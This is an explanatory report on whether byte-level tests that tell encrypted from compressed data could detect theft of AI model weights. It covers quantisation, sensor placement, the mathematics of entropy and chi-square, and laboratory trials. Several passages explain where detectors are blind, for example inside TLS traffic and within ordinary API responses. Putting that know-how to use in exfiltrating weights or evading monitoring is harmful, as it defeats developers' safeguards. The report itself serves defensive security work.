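# Telling encrypted from compressed traffic, and whether that can reveal theft of AI model weights

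## What a detector at the edge of an AI developer's network would see

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model outside its developer's control and without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this reason for guarding its weights when it tightened its security in May 2025. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a network, and egress is the traffic that leaves a network. In practice, a developer's security staff need to know whether they can tell from the bytes of a very large outgoing transfer that it carries model weights.

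For almost twenty years researchers have built tests that distinguish encrypted data from compressed data by the bytes alone, first with statistics and later with small neural networks. Whether such a test can reveal theft of model weights depends a good deal on where in the network it runs, because at some points the bytes carry no information about the contents.

### Weights, quantisation and size

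A weight is a number, typically a small one such as 0.1 or −0.003, and the largest models have a trillion or more. A weight file is mostly these numbers written one after another, grouped into large tables called tensors, with a short description of the layout. Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per weight.

Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits each, at some loss of precision. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on a language model, sets out one common way of going from 16 bits to 8. The software finds the largest absolute value in a tensor, $a_{\max}$, and divides it by the largest number that the 8-bit format can hold, $F_{\max}$, which gives a scale $s$. It then divides each weight $x$ by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest value that the format can represent, an operation written $Q$ below. To use the weight later, the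 computer multiplies by the scale again:

$$s = \frac{a_{\max}}{F_{\max}}, \qquad q = Q\left(\frac{x}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,q$$

In this 8-bit format, $F_{\max}$ is 448. If the largest weight in a tensor is 0.5, the scale is about 0.00112. A weight of 0.1 becomes 89.6, which rounds to 88, and converting it back gives about 0.098. Nobody can recover the original 0.1 from the file, but the conversion shrank the model in the report from 63.5 GB to 32 GB, although a few sensitive components stayed at 16 bits.

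Reducing a model's weights to 4 bits lowers its performance surprisingly little. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another large language model, which needs at least 646 GB of memory to run at 8 bits and 370 GB at 4 bits, while its average score on eleven tests falls only from 78.95 to 78.19. A 4-bit copy would therefore be well worth stealing, so a defender cannot assume that a stolen file is the same size as the original.

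A weight file's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight, so a trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1 TB. Published files come close to the calculated size. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, gave 1.03 TB for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 594 GB for a successor with the same number of parameters. He attributed the drop to 4-bit quantisation. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the download is only 1.56 TB, as Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, which fits the 4-bit storage format that NVIDIA lists for the model. The excess over 4 bits is expected because a quantised file also stores scales and any weights left at higher precision.

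Transfer time is the size in bits divided by the speed of the link.

| What leaves the network | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 14.4 days |

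Data centres often have much faster links than these. At 100 Gbit/s, the 1 TB file takes 80 seconds to transfer, so an alarm that takes an hour to reach a person comes too late. At 10 Mbit/s, the transfer takes more than a week, which gives staff time to stop it. This is the reasoning behind egress limits, which cap how much data may leave.

### Why compressed and encrypted bytes look alike

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, re-encodes data in fewer bits so that software can restore the original exactly. Encryption uses a secret key to scramble data into ciphertext, which is useless to anyone without the key. The two methods produce bytes that look similar.

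A byte has 256 possible values. In 25,600 bytes of plain English text, the space occurs roughly 4,600 times, the letter "e" about 2,600 times, and the letter "z" perhaps 15 times, while more than half of the 256 values never occur. In 25,600 bytes of ciphertext, every value occurs about 100 times, and nearly all the counts fall between 70 and 130, the spread expected from chance alone. The same amount of data from the middle of a zip file also gives counts around 100. These tend to vary slightly more than chance alone would produce, but the difference is too small to notice in a list of the counts.

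The zip file looks nearly random because a compressor saves space by exploiting patterns. The method inside zip replaces repeated strings with short references to their earlier occurrence, and it gives frequent symbols shorter codes than rare ones. Any pattern left in the output could have been used to shrink the file further, so the better the compressor works, the closer its output is to random bytes. A cipher's output must look random for a different reason: a visible pattern would reveal something about the message. Compressed data still differ from encrypted data because they must follow the rules of their format, so that any copy of the right program can unpack them without a key.

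Byte entropy measures how evenly byte values are distributed, from 0 bits per byte when every byte is the same to 8 when all values are equally common. In *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) estimated it for 10,000 pieces of encrypted data and of files in popular formats. In blocks of 2,048 bytes, the entropy ranges of zip and rar archives, JPEG images and MP3 audio all overlapped with that of ciphertext. Only PNG images had a range that did not overlap with that of ciphertext, although they use the same compression method as zip. De Gaspari and colleagues suspect that differences in file structure and software explain this.

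They worked with blocks because a whole file is usually easy to identify. A zip archive, for example, has a header and an index that identify it to a program that reads them. Someone who examines network packets or a damaged disk often has only a fragment of a file, usually 512 bytes to 64 KB long, and the statistics of its bytes may be the only evidence of what it is.

Quantised weights don't necessarily look like compressed or encrypted data. Quantisation rounds numbers, but it isn't designed to remove every pattern, as compression is, or to hide patterns, as encryption is. Only measurement can show whether a quantised file looks like a compressed one, though people may expect it to because it is smaller than the original.

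### Where to inspect the traffic

The simplest place for a sensor is the link between the developer's network and the internet. Most web and API traffic there is encrypted with TLS, the standard protocol for such connections. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current specification, states that only the two endpoints can see the data. An observer can still record the timing and amount of data exchanged, though the endpoints may add padding to obscure the amount.

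The sensor also sees the network addresses at both ends and often the server's name, which the client sends unencrypted in its first message. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies an extension that encrypts this name too. An observer can then tell which hosting provider a connection goes to, but not which of the provider's customers it is reaching.

A byte classifier at the network's edge can't pick out stolen weights inside TLS, where everything is ciphertext. The correct label for a software update, a customer's chat and a stolen model is "encrypted" in each case. De Gaspari and colleagues mention that entropy tests can check that all traffic leaving a network is encrypted, as privacy rules may require for sensitive data. That check flags low entropy, whereas a search for disguised stolen weights would look for high entropy. A detector can still see the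 traffic's volume, direction, destination and timing. The US standards agency NIST recommends comparing the volume and types of traffic with what an organisation expects. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) adopt this advice in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most valuable models against state attackers.

**Inside a decrypting proxy.** A decrypting proxy is a gateway that decrypts TLS traffic so that software can inspect it. When a machine inside the network contacts an outside server, it sets up a TLS connection with the proxy instead, whose certificate the company has configured its machines to trust. The proxy reads the contents and forwards them to the server over a second TLS connection.

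Under TLS 1.2, many companies used monitoring tools that held a server's private key and could often decrypt copies of the traffic without intercepting the connection. TLS 1.3 uses connection keys that nobody can later work out from the server's long-term key, so a thief who obtains that key can't read old traffic. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025) explains that this change also stops monitoring tools from decrypting traffic this way. NIST's announcement of the finished guide, *Now Available*, reports that the agency and its industry partners showed how to regain this visibility. Their demonstration covered application servers in data centres that the enterprise controls, not every connection that a machine might open to the outside.

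When a proxy does decrypt the connection, it has access to the full web address, the declared file type, often a file name, and the payload. If the payload is an ordinary file, its first bytes usually identify the format without any statistical analysis. A byte classifier is useful when there is no readable header, or when the inspection system examines only pieces of a long stream. Some applications also encrypt data before passing it to TLS, as backup software commonly does. The proxy can then remove the TLS encryption but has no key for the layer underneath.

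AI developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that customers' programs use to send requests and receive answers. All the answers can pass through one gateway, and the developer knows they should be text, or images and sound in a few known formats. The gateway can receive each message complete and unencrypted, so it can check whether the message is a valid answer, which is easier than telling encrypted data from compressed data. Raw binary data in a text field fails this check immediately. An image has high entropy, but a program can decode all of it to confirm that it is an image.

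Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe two filters for text at this point. One searches for suspicious surface patterns, such as long runs of digits. The other uses a language model to measure how surprising a message is and flags messages that would rarely appear in ordinary traffic. They regard both as simple first defences that a capable attacker can get past. An entropy test would work no better there, because text with hidden data can have the same byte counts as ordinary text.

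Traffic volume is also a weaker clue at the gateway than elsewhere. Rinberg and colleagues note that companies that serve models to customers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. In their example, a compromised server could send out a 1 TB model within ordinary responses in about a day.

### What an alarm would mean

Discussions of detection often conflate three questions: whether a payload has high entropy, whether it is encrypted or compressed, and whether it consists of model weights. Counting how often each byte value occurs answers the first. Telling encryption from compression takes a finer test, and researchers have spent most of their effort on this problem. Neither test identifies model weights, since an encrypted payroll backup would produce the same results as encrypted weights.

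A classifier that must choose between "encrypted" and "compressed" has no correct label for a weight file that is neither. De Gaspari and colleagues also built a classifier with more labels, covering encrypted data, general-purpose archives, and PNG, JPEG, PDF, MP3, office and video files. It has no label for model weights, so it would mislabel them too.

Even a detector that recognised weights perfectly would not show whether anyone had stolen them, because companies also send weights out on purpose. The French company Mistral did so in October 2026, when it published a model with a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). To identify theft, somebody has to compare the alarm with a record of approved transfers.

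The usefulness of a detector's alarms depends on three quantities. The detection rate is the share of thefts that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate transfers that do. If a detector flags 90 of 100 staged thefts and 100 of 10,000 legitimate transfers, its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. The base rate is the share of all examined transfers that are thefts. Researchers can measure the first two rates in a laboratory, but the base rate depends on the network, and for the theft of model weights it is presumably tiny. When thefts are that rare, nearly all alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

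Most published error rates are for single fragments, and a 1 TB transfer contains about 122 million fragments of 8 KB. To predict how often the alarm will go off, a developer needs the error rate for whole transfers, which depends on how the detector combines its results for the fragments.

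## What mathematics says can and cannot be told apart

A byte test compares how often each byte value appears in a fragment with what chance would produce if all 256 values were equally likely. Chance variation hides small departures from equal frequencies in a short fragment but averages out in a long one, so what the test can detect depends largely on the length of the data. The same arithmetic applies to a whole transfer, which gives a defender far more data than a single fragment.

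### Entropy estimates run low on short fragments

Suppose a fragment has $N$ bytes and the value $i$ occurs $n_i$ times. The usual estimate of byte entropy, the plug-in estimate, puts the observed frequencies $f_i = n_i/N$ in place of the unknown probabilities:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} f_i \log_2 f_i$$

The entropy estimate comes out too low on short fragments. A 32-byte fragment can contain at most 32 different values, so its estimate can't exceed 5 bits per byte, however random the bytes are. *Detecting Subverted Cryptographic Protocols by Entropy Checking* (Olivain and Goubault-Larrecq, 2006) gives an average of 4.88 bits for 32 random bytes, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The paper's encrypted sample of that length scored 4.94, and 32 bytes of program code scored 3.98. Both scores are well below the 8 bits expected of long random data, but only the code's is far from the 4.88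 expected of 32 random bytes.

For longer fragments of random bytes, the average is approximately

$$E[\hat H] \approx 8 - \frac{255}{2N\ln 2}$$

This gives 7.64 bits at 512 bytes and 7.98 at 8,192. The formula is a little high for short fragments. A more exact one that Olivain and Goubault-Larrecq use gives 7.59 at 512 bytes and the same 7.98 at 8,192. The Miller–Madow correction, a standard remedy, adds back $(k-1)/(2N\ln 2)$, where $k$ is the number of different byte values in the fragment. About 221 of the 256 values occur in 512 random bytes, so the correction raises the estimate to about 7.90, still short of 8. Olivain and Goubault-Larrecq prefer to leave the estimate uncorrected and compare it with the average for random data of the same length.

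A fixed entropy cut-off does not account for fragment length. A rule that labels anything above 7.9 bits per byte as encrypted would miss practically all ciphertext in 512-byte fragments. The same rule would label 8,192-byte fragments as encrypted even if their true entropy were 0.05 bits per byte below the maximum of 8, a shortfall that is easy to detect at that length.

### How chi-square responds to a small shortfall

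The chi-square statistic measures the same kind of departure in a form that is easier to analyse. It takes the difference between each count and the expected count, $N/256$, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=0}^{255} \frac{(n_i - N/256)^2}{N/256}$$

Its behaviour on random bytes follows from counting matches. Let $C$ be the number of pairs of positions in the fragment that hold the same byte value. A value that occurs $n_i$ times contributes $n_i(n_i-1)/2$ such pairs, and substituting this into the formula gives

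$$\chi^2 = 256 - N + \frac{512\,C}{N}$$

In random data any two bytes match with probability 1/256, so the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs yield $N(N-1)/512$ matches on average. This makes the mean of chi-square exactly 255 at every length. Whether one pair matches doesn't affect the probability that another does, even when the two share a byte, so the variances of the pairs add. Chi-square therefore has a variance of $510(1-1/N)$ and a standard deviation of about 22.6. Casino, Choo and Patsakis (2019), in *HEDGE*, measured almost exactly these values on encrypted fragments of 1 to 64 KB.

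Now let the bytes come from a source with a small entropy shortfall $D$, and let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the probability $p_i$ of value $i$ and 1/256. Ineza, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware*, point out that the shortfall equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For small deviations it reduces to a sum of squares:

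$$D = \sum_i p_i \log_2(256\,p_i) \approx \frac{128}{\ln 2}\sum_i \delta_i^2$$

Two bytes from this source match with probability $1/256 + \sum_i\delta_i^2$, slightly more often than random bytes do. The extra matches raise the average chi-square to

$$E[\chi^2] = 255 + 256(N-1)\sum_i\delta_i^2 \approx 255 + 1.39\,N D$$

where 1.39 is $2\ln 2$. A shortfall of 0.01 bits arises, for example, when half of the byte values occur 12% more often than their even share and the other half 12% less often. For a shortfall of 0.001 bits, the corresponding figure is just under 4%.

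| Fragment length | Average entropy estimate for random bytes | Rise in chi-square if D = 0.01 | Rise in chi-square if D = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 7.59 | 7 (0.3 standard deviations) | 0.7 (0.03) |
| 2,048 bytes | 7.91 | 28 (1.3) | 2.8 (0.1) |
| 8,192 bytes | 7.98 | 114 (5.0) | 11 (0.5) |
| 65,536 bytes | 7.997 | 909 (40) | 91 (4.0) |

At 512 bytes, a rise of 7 in chi-square is hard to distinguish from chance variation, which has a standard deviation of 22.6. A test could classify a fragment as non-random when chi-square exceeds 323, three standard deviations above the mean. It would wrongly flag about 1 in 400 truly random fragments and detect fewer than 1 in 100 of the 512-byte fragments with a shortfall of 0.01. At 8,192 bytes, it would detect about 93% of fragments with that shortfall. With a shortfall of 0.001, the average rise reaches five standard deviations only at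 about 81,000 bytes. Because chi-square has a longer upper tail than the bell curve, random fragments exceed five standard deviations about once in 200,000, rather than once in 3.5 million.

The entropy estimate adds almost nothing to this. Olivain and Goubault-Larrecq show that close to 8 bits it is nearly a rescaled chi-square:

$$\hat H \approx 8 - \frac{\chi^2}{2N\ln 2}$$

Substituting the mean of 255 gives back the bias formula, and substituting the standard deviation of 22.6 gives a spread of $16.3/N$ bits, which matches their simulations.

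Some everyday formats have shortfalls not far above those in the table. Ineza and colleagues estimated $\sum_i\delta_i^2$ for eleven file types and obtained 0.000082 for PNG images, 0.000129 for JPEG images and 0.00025 for MP4 video. These correspond to shortfalls of about 0.015, 0.024 and 0.046 bits, and a chi-square test would reach five sigma after roughly 5,400, 3,400 and 1,800 bytes. These values don't transfer well between collections of files. PNG is the closest to uniform in these measurements, but it was the only format that De Gaspari and colleagues could separate from ciphertext by entropy alone.

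### How much data any test needs

A cleverer statistic might seem to offer a way to manage with less data. Paninski (2008), in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, proved a limit that applies to every test. He measured the distance of a source from uniform as $\varepsilon = \sum_i|\delta_i|$ and showed that no test can reliably detect all sources at that distance if

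$$N^2\varepsilon^4 < m\ln 5$$

where $m$ is the number of possible values. For bytes, $m$ is 256 and the limit works out at about $20/\varepsilon^2$ samples. In the 12% example $\varepsilon$ is 0.118, so no test is reliable below about 1,460 bytes. If a shortfall of 0.001 has the same even shape, the limit is about 14,600 bytes.

Paninski's proof groups the byte values into 128 pairs and makes one randomly chosen value in each pair slightly more common and the other slightly rarer. There are $2^{128}$ such patterns, and samples look nearly uniform when the pattern is unknown. For 512 bytes and a shortfall of 0.01, his inequality implies that the detection rate of any test, averaged over the patterns, exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most 23 percentage points.

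Chi-square does about as well as this limit permits. Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*, review the research that established that the required number of samples is proportional to $\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2$. Chi-square amounts to counting matching pairs, a method that achieves that rate, as Aliakbarpour and Silwal (2019) note in *Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples*. The 81,000 bytes needed at a shortfall of 0.001 are five to six times Paninski's limit, partly because five sigma is a strict standard.

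The limit applies to tests that must detect any pattern, and a defender who knows the pattern can do much better. In the 12% example, suppose the defender knows which 128 values are the common ones and counts how many bytes of a 512-byte fragment are among them. The count averages 256 for random data, with a standard deviation of 11, and 286 for the biased source. The difference is 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 for chi-square. Real compressors don't favour exactly half of the byte values, but if a format leaves the same pattern in every file, a classifier can learn it from examples. De Gaspari and colleagues turned to neural networks because a single statistic discards the shape of the distribution, whereas a network can use all 256 frequencies.

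Byte counts also don't record order. Olivain and Goubault-Larrecq give the example of the values 0 to 255 repeated in sequence, which has the maximum entropy of 8 bits. Its chi-square is 0, so a test on byte counts would flag it only if the test also rejected counts that are too even. Counting pairs of neighbouring bytes immediately reveals the pattern, but there are 65,536 possible pairs. Because the required sample grows with $\sqrt m$, detecting a deviation of a given size $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as much data as with single bytes. An 8 KB fragment contains only 8,191 neighbouring pairs. Paninski designed a test for such sparse data that counts the values occurring exactly once. Any bias makes repeats more likely and so lowers that number.

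### Pooling evidence over a long transfer

A defender who sees all 122 million of the 8 KB fragments in a 1 TB transfer can combine the evidence most sensitively by adding up their byte counts and computing a single chi-square with $N = 10^{12}$. The average result then reaches five sigma at a shortfall of $8\times10^{-11}$ bits per byte. In the two-halves example, half of the byte values would then be more common than they should be by about one part in 100,000.

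Adding up counts across fragments works only if the fragments are biased in the same direction. Suppose the values 0 to 127 are 12% too common in half of the fragments, and the values 128 to 255 are 12% too common in the rest. Each 8 KB fragment has an average chi-square of about 369, but the biases cancel in the totals for the transfer. Aliakbarpour and Silwal state a condition that rules this out: for each value, either all sources produce it at least as often as expected, or all produce it at most as often. Under that condition, a test on the pooled samples needs no more data than a test on a single source. They also show that without it, pooling can hide the bias completely. If each source can produce only one value, picked at random, and contributes one sample, the pooled samples look exactly uniform even though every source is far from uniform.

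Compressed files can easily violate the condition, because a program such as zip builds new code tables to suit the data and a long transfer may contain many files. The defender can then compute chi-square for each fragment and add the results. For $K$ fragments, the sum has a mean of $255K$ and a standard deviation of $22.6\sqrt K$, while the increase caused by a shortfall grows in proportion to $K$. Over 122 million fragments, a shortfall of $9\times10^{-7}$ bits per byte raises the expected sum by five standard deviations. This test is about 11,000 times less sensitive than pooling the counts, but deviations in different fragments can't cancel, because squaring removes their direction.

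Garg and colleagues prove that a test can need to know which samples came from the same source. They take two samples from each of many sources and ask whether the average of the sources' distributions is uniform. A test that ignores which samples share a source fails even when the number of samples is a fixed fraction of the number of possible values. A test that weights matches within a source differently from matches between sources succeeds with far fewer samples. In their model, samples taken close together in time can count as coming from one source, and neighbouring bytes in a data stream fit that description.

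A defender with a terabyte of traffic has enough data to test, and the main difficulty becomes the packaging around it. TLS divides traffic into records of at most 16 KB, each with a short unencrypted header whose first byte is always 23 when the record carries application data. A terabyte needs at least 61 million records, so the value 23 occurs about 61 million more times than expected in random data, where chance would change its count by only about 62,000. A pooled test on the raw stream would therefore report perfectly encrypted traffic as non-random. Olivain and Goubault-Larrecq observed a similar effect in an old version of SSH, a protocol for remote logins, where unencrypted length fields kept the entropy of whole connections at about 7.95 bits. Anyone who pools a long transfer has to remove every such header first. Even then, a significant result shows only that something in the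 stream isn't random, and the cause may be trivial.

### Why ciphertext leaves nothing to find

No amount of pooling helps against the ciphertext itself. Cryptographers require a modern cipher's output to be pseudorandom, a property they define through a contest. A testing program $A$ receives either ciphertext or truly random bytes of the same length, and it answers 0 or 1. Its advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{ciphertext})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{random bytes})=1]\right|$$

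The cipher passes if every program that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage. The definition covers chi-square tests, entropy estimates and neural networks, which are all such programs, and any others invented later.

In a strict sense, ciphertext is far from random. AES, the most widely used cipher, can stretch a 128-bit key into a stream as long as the message, then combine the stream with the message. With the other settings fixed, a terabyte of that stream can take only $2^{128}$ forms, a minute share of all possible terabytes. A test could try every key, but at a billion billion keys per second this would take about ten trillion years. In a common way of using AES, the stream also never repeats a 16-byte block. A terabyte of random bytes would contain a repeat with a probability of only about $6\times10^{-18}$, so this difference is too small for a useful detector.

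Nobody has proved that AES or any other practical cipher meets the definition. People trust these ciphers because experts have tried for decades to break them and failed. A flaw in AES that showed up in byte counts would be a major discovery, so if a defender's byte test finds a real shortfall in data that should be encrypted, the likely explanation is a header, a software fault or a part that someone left unencrypted.

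The definition also implies that no byte test can tell encrypted weights from an encrypted payroll backup. A program that could tell them apart could also tell at least one of them from random bytes, which the definition rules out.

### How close compression comes to random output

Compression offers no such guarantee. A good compressor is only expected to leave no pattern that could be used to shrink the file further. *On the Randomness of Compressed Data* (Klein and Shapira, 2020) gives the example of a file in which 56% of the compressed bits are ones. A second compressor could use this imbalance to make the file about 1% smaller, so the first one can't have been ideal.

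Information theorists have proved versions of this intuition for very long inputs. In *Source codes as random number generators*, Visweswariah, Kulkarni and Verdú (1998) proved that, under general conditions, optimal variable-length compression also generates random bits at the highest possible rate. They also showed in what sense this holds for the Lempel–Ziv method, which needs no advance knowledge of the data and is an ancestor of the method used in zip. In *Folklore in source coding*, Han (2005) confirmed the common belief that a compressor's output looks almost completely random when it works at the optimal rate and its probability of error tends to zero.

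Whether compressed output counts as "almost" uniform depends on the measure. Hayashi explains in *Second order asymptotics in fixed-length source coding and intrinsic randomness* that Han divided the output's total shortfall from uniformity by its length, so a total that grows more slowly than the length counts as vanishing. Variational distance is a stricter measure, equal to the largest advantage any test could have with unlimited computing time. By that measure, the output of a fixed-length compressor that rarely makes errors is not uniform, because keeping errors rare requires allowing for slightly more possible outputs than the source can fill evenly.

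Hayashi finds that the total shortfall does not vanish even when divided by the square root of the length. If a compressed terabyte's total shortfall in bits equaled the square root of its length in bytes, it would be a million bits, or a millionth of a bit per byte. The summed chi-square described above could just about detect that amount if all of it appeared in the byte counts, which the theory doesn't guarantee. Removing the remaining shortfall requires extra random bits shared by the compressor and decompressor. According to *Lossless and lossy source compression with near-uniform output* (2015), the number of shared bits must grow faster than the square root of the length.

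Practical compressors leave much more structure than this. Zip uses Huffman coding, which gives frequent symbols shorter codes. The output of Huffman coding is provably random if the symbols are independent and every probability is a power of one half. For instance, symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can have the codes 0, 11, 100 and 101, and each new bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. Real data don't meet these conditions. As Klein and Shapira point out, "q" in English is almost always followed by "u", so consecutive letters aren't independent. In their comparison of methods, the output of arithmetic coding, which doesn't round code lengths to whole bits, seemed perfectly random, while Huffman and Lempel–Ziv output still contained many dependencies.

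They explain what causes one of these dependencies in LZW, a member of the Lempel–Ziv family. LZW replaces strings with numbered entries in a dictionary that doubles in size whenever it is full, so the lower half is always in use and the upper half only partly. This makes numbers starting with 0 more common than numbers starting with 1. If all the entries in use were equally likely, the leading bit would be 0 about 69% of the time, averaged over the time the dictionary takes to fill. This bias is compatible with the theorem on Lempel–Ziv because it affects only one bit of each number, and that bit matters less as the dictionary grows and the numbers get longer. Practical versions, however, stop the growth at some point.

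A defender can also try to decompress the data, since random bytes usually soon break the rules of a real format or fail its checksum. An ideal compressor would defeat this test too. Every possible string of bits would decompress to a plausible file, because any string that didn't would be wasted space.

### What a test result can establish

Byte tests can detect only leftover structure, not encryption itself. If data falls significantly short of random once its headers are removed, it is not properly encrypted. Finding no significant shortfall is much weaker evidence that data is encrypted, because ciphertext, the output of an excellent compressor and the output of a random number generator all give a chi-square of around 255, and so does a mildly structured file if the fragment is too short. A classifier's "encrypted" label therefore means only that it found no structure it can recognise.

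Unencrypted model weights would pass for ciphertext only if their entropy were so close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte that a test could not detect the shortfall in the amount of data examined. A chi-square test on a single 8 KB fragment can detect a shortfall above about 0.01 bits per byte. No theorem establishes whether a weight file's shortfall is above or below that threshold.

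## Laboratory trials of statistical tests

Some of the earliest experiments on how closely compressed files resemble random output were designed for monitoring outgoing traffic. In a 2007 master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Detection of encrypted streams for egress monitoring*, Malhotra looked for statistics that could show whether the contents of packets were encrypted. Most traffic-analysis tools read those contents but could not make that distinction. According to a summary by Casino and colleagues, Malhotra found that byte entropy sorts low-entropy streams accurately, but that distinguishing between high-entropy streams requires another technique, such as the chi-square test. Malhotra also noted that the fixed bytes at the start of many compressed files help to identify them.

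Casino and colleagues quote no error rates from the thesis. De Gaspari and colleagues list it among the entropy-based proposals, which they criticize for treating high entropy as a sign of encryption, but also among the works that apply chi-square. Their criticism therefore applies to the thesis's entropy step, not to the chi-square step that follows.

Speirs and Cole (2007) had already applied for a patent in November 2005 on a method that computes a randomness statistic for part of the input and uses it to label the data compressed or encrypted. *ExFILD*, a University of Delaware thesis on data leaving a network, proposed measuring entropy over a whole session instead of a single packet to get more accurate values. This is sensible because entropy estimates tend to be too low for short fragments.

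### Randomness and compressibility of disk fragments

More detailed error rates came from digital forensics, where investigators may have to judge the contents of a disk from a random sample of its sectors. Roussev and Garfinkel argued in 2009 that existing methods could not separate compressed from encrypted fragments, because neither has patterns to exploit. In *Approaches to the classification of high entropy file fragments* (2013), Penrose, Macfarlane and Buchanan tried two methods that don't rely on patterns typical of a format.

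The researchers took documents from a public collection, compressed each one with zip, gzip, bzip2 and WinRAR, and encrypted it with the ciphers AES, Triple DES and Twofish. They picked one 4,096-byte fragment at random from each file, excluding the first and last fragments so that no header could reveal the format. This produced 25,000 fragments for training and 49,000 for testing, from separate sets of documents.

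The first method used tests from SP 800-22, a suite that NIST published for checking random number generators. Each test produces a p-value, the probability that random data would give a result at least as extreme. Penrose and colleagues cut each fragment into 64 sequences of 512 bits and ran nine tests on every sequence. For each test they recorded how many of the 64 sequences passed and how evenly the p-values were spread, since random data should give evenly spread p-values. Two of the tests report two results each, so each fragment yielded 22 numbers. A small neural network used these numbers to classify the fragment as encrypted or compressed.

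At 4 KB, the network correctly identified 92% of the encrypted fragments and 67% of the compressed ones. The paper's abstract reports 91% and 82% for 4 KB fragments, but the detailed results show that the 82% comes from a smaller test on 8 KB fragments.

The second method compressed each fragment again. A lossless compressor can shrink fewer than one in a billion random fragments by more than four bytes, because there are too few shorter outputs to represent them all. Compressed files, by contrast, often retain some redundancy that a stronger compressor may remove. Penrose and colleagues used ZPAQ, which predicts each bit from the bits before it, and labelled a fragment "encrypted" if its recompressed size exceeded a cut-off. For 4 KB fragments, this correctly identified 76% of the encrypted ones and 70% of the compressed ones. The method mislabelled 24% of encrypted fragments even though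 almost none of them can shrink by more than a few bytes. The cut-off must therefore have lain within the range of sizes that random fragments normally produce, presumably because a lower one would have missed too many compressed fragments.

Penrose and colleagues then built a second collection with zip, bzip2 and 7-Zip, each at its default and maximum settings, and retrained the network. 7-Zip compressed the most, shrinking the documents by a factor of 2.13 on average, compared with 1.91 for zip. The table gives the share of fragments that the network labelled "compressed", with the three compressors at their default settings.

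| Fragment length | zip | bzip2 | 7-Zip | Encrypted (wrongly labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 70% | 62% | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| 8 KB | 86% | 68% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| 16 KB | 92% | 71% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Longer fragments improved accuracy on zip and bzip2, as the mathematics predicts, but reduced it on 7-Zip. Penrose and colleagues called this anomalous and left it for future work. Their counts, in the last two columns, suggest that the network could not tell 7-Zip output from ciphertext at any length. It labelled 7-Zip fragments "compressed" as often as it mislabelled ciphertext, to within sampling error. As it got better at recognising random data in longer fragments, it also classified more of the 7-Zip output as random.

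Recompression did a little better here. At 8 KB, it labelled 49% of default 7-Zip fragments "compressed", against 22% of encrypted ones, so ZPAQ detected some structure that the randomness tests missed. At 7-Zip's maximum setting, the figure was 27%, hardly better than guessing.

Overall accuracy depends heavily on which compressors the researchers included. At 4 KB, the randomness tests identified 67% of compressed fragments in the first collection and 49% in the second, where a third of the compressed fragments came from 7-Zip.

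Much longer samples seem to help. Penrose and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2010) in which the output of every compression method failed the NIST tests, and another by Zhao and colleagues (2011) that used 100 MB files and 188 tests and separated encrypted from compressed files well. Someone with a single disk sector can't get a 100 MB sample, but 100 MB is only a ten-thousandth of a 1 TB weight file.

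### The three NIST tests in HEDGE

The full NIST suite has 15 tests, five of which require at least a million bits (125 KB), so they can't be used on short fragments. When Casino and colleagues designed HEDGE, a method for classifying individual packets, they looked for tests that were quick, worked on as little as 1 KB and gave different results for compressed and encrypted data. They kept three, all of which examine bits, whereas chi-square as used here counts bytes.

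The block frequency test checks whether ones and zeros are balanced throughout the data. It divides the sequence into blocks of $M$ bits, finds the share of ones $\pi_j$ in each block $j$, and adds up the squared deviations from one half:

$$\chi^2_{\text{block}} = 4M\sum_j\left(\pi_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

A surplus of ones in one block therefore can't cancel a shortage in another.

The cumulative sums test keeps a running total, adding 1 for each 1 bit and subtracting 1 for each 0 bit, and records the total's largest distance from zero. In 8 KB of random data (65,536 bits), that distance is typically about 320, and it exceeds about 720 in only 1% of fragments. A larger distance means that one bit value outnumbers the other over some long stretch.

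The approximate entropy test looks at order. It counts every overlapping pattern of $m$ bits and every overlapping pattern of $m+1$ bits, and it calculates from these counts how much information the extra bit adds on average. If the preceding $m$ bits are no help in predicting the next one, this quantity, written $\mathrm{ApEn}$, is close to its maximum of $\ln 2$. For a sequence of $n$ bits, the test statistic is

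$$\chi^2_{\text{ApEn}} = 2n\left(\ln 2 - \mathrm{ApEn}\right)$$

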